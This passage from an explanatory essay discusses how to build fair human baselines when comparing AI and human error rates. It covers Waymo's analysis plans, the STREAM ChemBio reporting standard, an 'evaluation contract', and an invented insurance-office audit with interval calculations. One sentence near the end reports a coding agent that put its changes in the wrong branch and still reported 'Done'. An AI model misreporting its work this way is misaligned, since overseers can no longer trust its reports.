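In a later paper for Waymo, Scanlon and colleagues recommend publishing the analysis plan early, ideally before the machine has driven any miles. They note that more data can increase the risk of bias, because an analyst with more possible comparisons has more chances to find a flattering one. The plan should name the data sources, the outcomes, the planned corrections and the mileage needed for a significant result. Researchers should also decide in advance which period the results will cover. The International Organization for Standardization is now developing a standard for such studies, partly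 prompted by the checklist.

### STREAM and the reporting of AI tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for how AI companies report benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its eight authors include researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the policy institute GovAI and METR. They consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies.

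Five of the 28 criteria concern baselines. A company that tested people should report:

- how many took part, their qualifications and how it recruited them
- their scores, the uncertainty, and any differences between their test and the model's
- how much time they had, what resources they could use and what motivated them to do well

A company that didn't test people should explain why and offer another comparison. Its own report must include both, even if the benchmark's original paper already does.

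A robotaxi company benefits from a high human error rate, but a company testing its model for dangerous abilities may benefit from a high human score, because a model that does worse than experts looks safer. McCaslin and colleagues warn that poorly motivated participants could make a model look more dangerous than it is.

STREAM covers only reporting. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a company can meet the standard with a badly flawed evaluation, as long as it gives readers enough information to see the flaws. For example, a company could test three tired students and fully meet the baseline criteria by describing them accurately.

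In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) give evidence on how well companies meet these criteria. They graded reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against 23 criteria. Eight criteria were each fully met by at least one report, another 8 were at best partly met, and the remaining 7 were not met by any report. Results for individual tests were worse. For its best-documented test, the Gemini report at least partly met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria.

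The Gemini report also gave no scores for human experts. Reed and colleagues took expert scores from other papers and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the others. But on one test, the experts had to select every correct answer while the model had to pick only one, so that comparison favoured the model.

All three graders had helped write STREAM, although they showed their assessments to the companies and considered any objections. The reports also predate the standard, so the grades don't show whether companies have followed it since. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a newer tool that checks how developers and others report AI evaluations in general. It still found systematic gaps in reporting across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

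Researchers who build benchmarks have similar habits. In the audit by Kang and colleagues, 47 of the 49 papers with a human baseline gave a numerical score, but only one mentioned a time limit.

### The evaluation contract

In September 2026, Lin and colleagues proposed an "evaluation contract" for AI systems already in use. The contract is a written statement of the assumptions that connect the data to a claim. In it, the evaluator specifies the ability being evaluated, the exposure, the conditions, how the data came about, and who controls the data and the comparison.

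California's disengagement reports show why the first of these matters. Companies testing automated cars had to report how often the software disengaged or the test driver took over. A company that has cautious test drivers or tests on difficult streets will report more disengagements even if its software is better. Lin and colleagues note that the state never intended the reports for ranking companies.

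The company running an AI system usually has the best data and the strongest interest in the result. One proposal is to keep the company involved but add outside audits, controlled access to data and independent replication. Developers should also plan what to record before they launch a system, because nobody can recover exposure data that were never collected.

Lin and colleagues describe the contract as conceptual. It contains no method for calculating an error rate, and they haven't shown that it works outside driving. It requires evaluators to document how they collected the data but not to measure how many errors the data leave out, so a hospital could fully document its incident reports and still miss nearly all of its medication errors.

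### Ten steps for a human baseline

The cases and the published standards together suggest ten steps:

| Step | Case that shows the need | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Tesla's figures describe FSD with a supervising driver, not FSD alone | RAVE, evaluation contract |
| 2. Name the reference population | Drunk drivers belong in an estimate of harm prevented, but not in a standard of good driving | Synthesis; STREAM covers describing the people tested |
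| 3. Define the error and its unit | 43% of observed medication errors were doses given at the wrong time | RAVE, evaluation contract |
| 4. Search equally hard on both sides | Observers found 300 medication errors where incident reports contained one | Synthesis |
| 5. Match exposure and conditions | Road type explained most of Autopilot's apparent advantage in Goodall's estimate | RAVE, evaluation contract |
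| 6. Measure the share recorded | Nobody has tested how well the insurance institute's coders predict which crashes people report | Synthesis; RAVE allows corrections for underreporting |
| 7. Treat near misses separately | Two studies of filmed drivers found similar crash rates but a fivefold difference in near misses | Synthesis |
| 8. Publish the baseline before the result | Weighting by location first lowered and later raised Waymo's San Francisco baseline | Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo |
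| 9. Report a range under rival assumptions | Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes falls to 74% without the correction for unreported crashes | RAVE |
| 10. Let outsiders recompute it | The insurance institute found an 81% reduction in injury crashes using Waymo's mileage | Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, evaluation contract |

Searching equally hard for errors means that the same reviewers check the work of both people and AI systems, with the same instructions and the same time for each item, without knowing which produced it. The RAVE checklist comes closest to this, but it allows researchers to correct for unequal reporting afterwards. That is often the only option with police records, but in a new study it is better to prevent unequal reporting from the start.

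Even when reviewers search both sets of work equally hard, they can find a larger share of the errors in one than in the other, because people and machines make different mistakes. One way to measure these shares is to plant known errors in both sets and count how many the reviewers catch. The planted errors should resemble the mistakes each side really makes, because obvious ones would make the reviewers look better than they are.

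Publishing a baseline in advance can mean publishing the method for calculating it rather than a number. Waymo couldn't have known its final San Francisco baseline before it knew where its cars would drive, but it could publish the weighting method first and calculate the baseline from the miles driven.

Companies may refuse to give outsiders their raw data. For driver-assistance features, the US government and a group of carmakers with nearly 70% of the US market share data through MITRE, a research organisation that acts as an intermediary and protects each company's information. AI companies could share their error data this way too.

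### An invented office

Suppose an insurance office wants to know whether an AI system makes fewer errors than its clerks. The clerks' error log shows 4 errors in 1,000 files, because it contains only mistakes that a customer or colleague noticed. Auditors then check 1,000 of the clerks' files and 1,000 of the AI's, mixed together and without names:

| Comparison | Clerks' errors per 1,000 files | AI's errors per 1,000 files | Apparent result |
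|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks' log against audit of the AI | 4 | 20 | The AI makes five times as many errors |
| Same audit for both | 30 | 20 | The AI's error rate is 1 percentage point lower |

The 95% interval for the difference in the audit is:

**difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates of the clerks and the AI, 3% and 2%, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of files. The result is 1 percentage point plus or minus about 1.4, or about −0.4 to 2.4 points. The AI could be slightly worse than the clerks, but not close to five times as bad. The office would have to audit about 3,800 files from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point.

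Before the audit, the office has to specify what it is asserting about the AI. It might assert that the AI pays the wrong person or the wrong amount on ordinary claims less often than the clerks who do this work now. The baseline should then include new recruits and tired clerks, since the AI would replace their work too. A misspelt street name counts as an error only if it sends the money to the wrong place.

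The office should also assign files at random. Suppose 20% of the clerks' files are difficult, and clerks get 9% of those wrong but only 1.5% of the easy ones. They would make 30 errors per 1,000 files overall, but only 15 per 1,000 easy files. If the AI had received only easy files, its 20 errors should be compared with 15, not 30, and the AI would be worse than the clerks.

Near misses need a separate count. A clerk who types £1,500 instead of £150 and corrects it before sending the payment leaves no record of the mistake, while the AI's software may save every draft. The main count should include only payments that were wrong when they left the clerk or the AI, before any supervisor checked them.

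To see how many errors the auditors miss, the office could plant 50 in each set of files. If the auditors catch 45 of those in the clerks' files and 40 of those in the AI's, perhaps because the AI's files look tidier, the AI's advantage shrinks a little:

| Share of errors the auditors find, clerks and AI | Clerks' estimated errors per 1,000 | AI's estimated errors per 1,000 | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
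| 100% and 100% | 30 | 20 | 1.0 points |
| 90% and 90% | 33 | 22 | 1.1 points |
| 90% and 80% | 33 | 25 | 0.8 points |
| 90% and 60% | 33 | 33 | None |

If the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, catching 40 of 50 makes it unlikely that the true share of errors caught is 60%. The office should publish the whole range, because readers may doubt that the planted errors are as hard to find.

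The office can publish the clerks' baseline first even though the auditors check the clerks' and the AI's files mixed together. Before the audit, it can publish its definitions and sample size and have someone else keep the list of who processed each file. When the auditors have finished, that person can release the clerks' results before anyone calculates the AI's. The office can then remove customers' names from the files and give them to another auditor to repeat the check.

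### Does a good baseline cost too much?

One objection is that few organisations can afford all this. At ten minutes a file, auditing 2,000 files would take one person about two months, and auditing 7,600 would take about eight months. Expert work costs far more. In *TasteVal*, a human expert's attempt cost an average of $9,123.

But a method that is cheaper to run can cost more for each error it finds. In the study by Flynn and colleagues, chart review cost much less per dose than direct observation, but about $95 per error found, compared with about $41 for observation.

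The baseline also needs to be only as precise as the claim requires. Waymo's human baseline for injury crashes would have to be 5.6 times too high for its advantage to disappear, so a rough baseline is enough to show that its cars have fewer injury crashes. The office needs a much more precise one because its two error rates are close. If it can't afford that, it can still report that it found no clear difference. Several companies could share the cost of one baseline, since the same human results can be compared with many AI systems if the task and conditions stay the same.

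The objection is strongest for rare, serious errors. If one file in 10,000 contains a disastrous mistake, an audit of 1,000 files has a 90% chance of finding none. Complaints and court records may be the only practical source of data on such errors, and they are more complete for disastrous mistakes than for minor ones.

### Can the search be equal if machines log everything?

A machine logs everything it does, so another objection is that nobody can search a person's work as thoroughly. But the error count doesn't have to use the whole log. The office's auditors looked only at finished files, and the insurance institute removed robotaxi crashes that a person wouldn't have reported. The company can still use the full log to find and fix faults.

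A complete log of actions doesn't identify every error either. A car's sensors will usually register a collision, but an office AI that misreads a claim will log the wrong payment as a normal one. The coding agent that put its changes in the wrong branch reported "Done". Someone still has to check the AI's work, as well as the clerks'.

The objection does hold where an error leaves no trace in the finished work. If a nurse gives the wrong dose and charts the right one, no audit of charts will find it, while a robot's log may show the amount it gave. Researchers then have to watch the nurses, and they will miss some errors of a kind the robot's log would record. They can watch the robot in the same way and compare only the errors they see. The robot's log will also show how many of its errors they missed, which gives a first estimate of how many they missed among the nurses.
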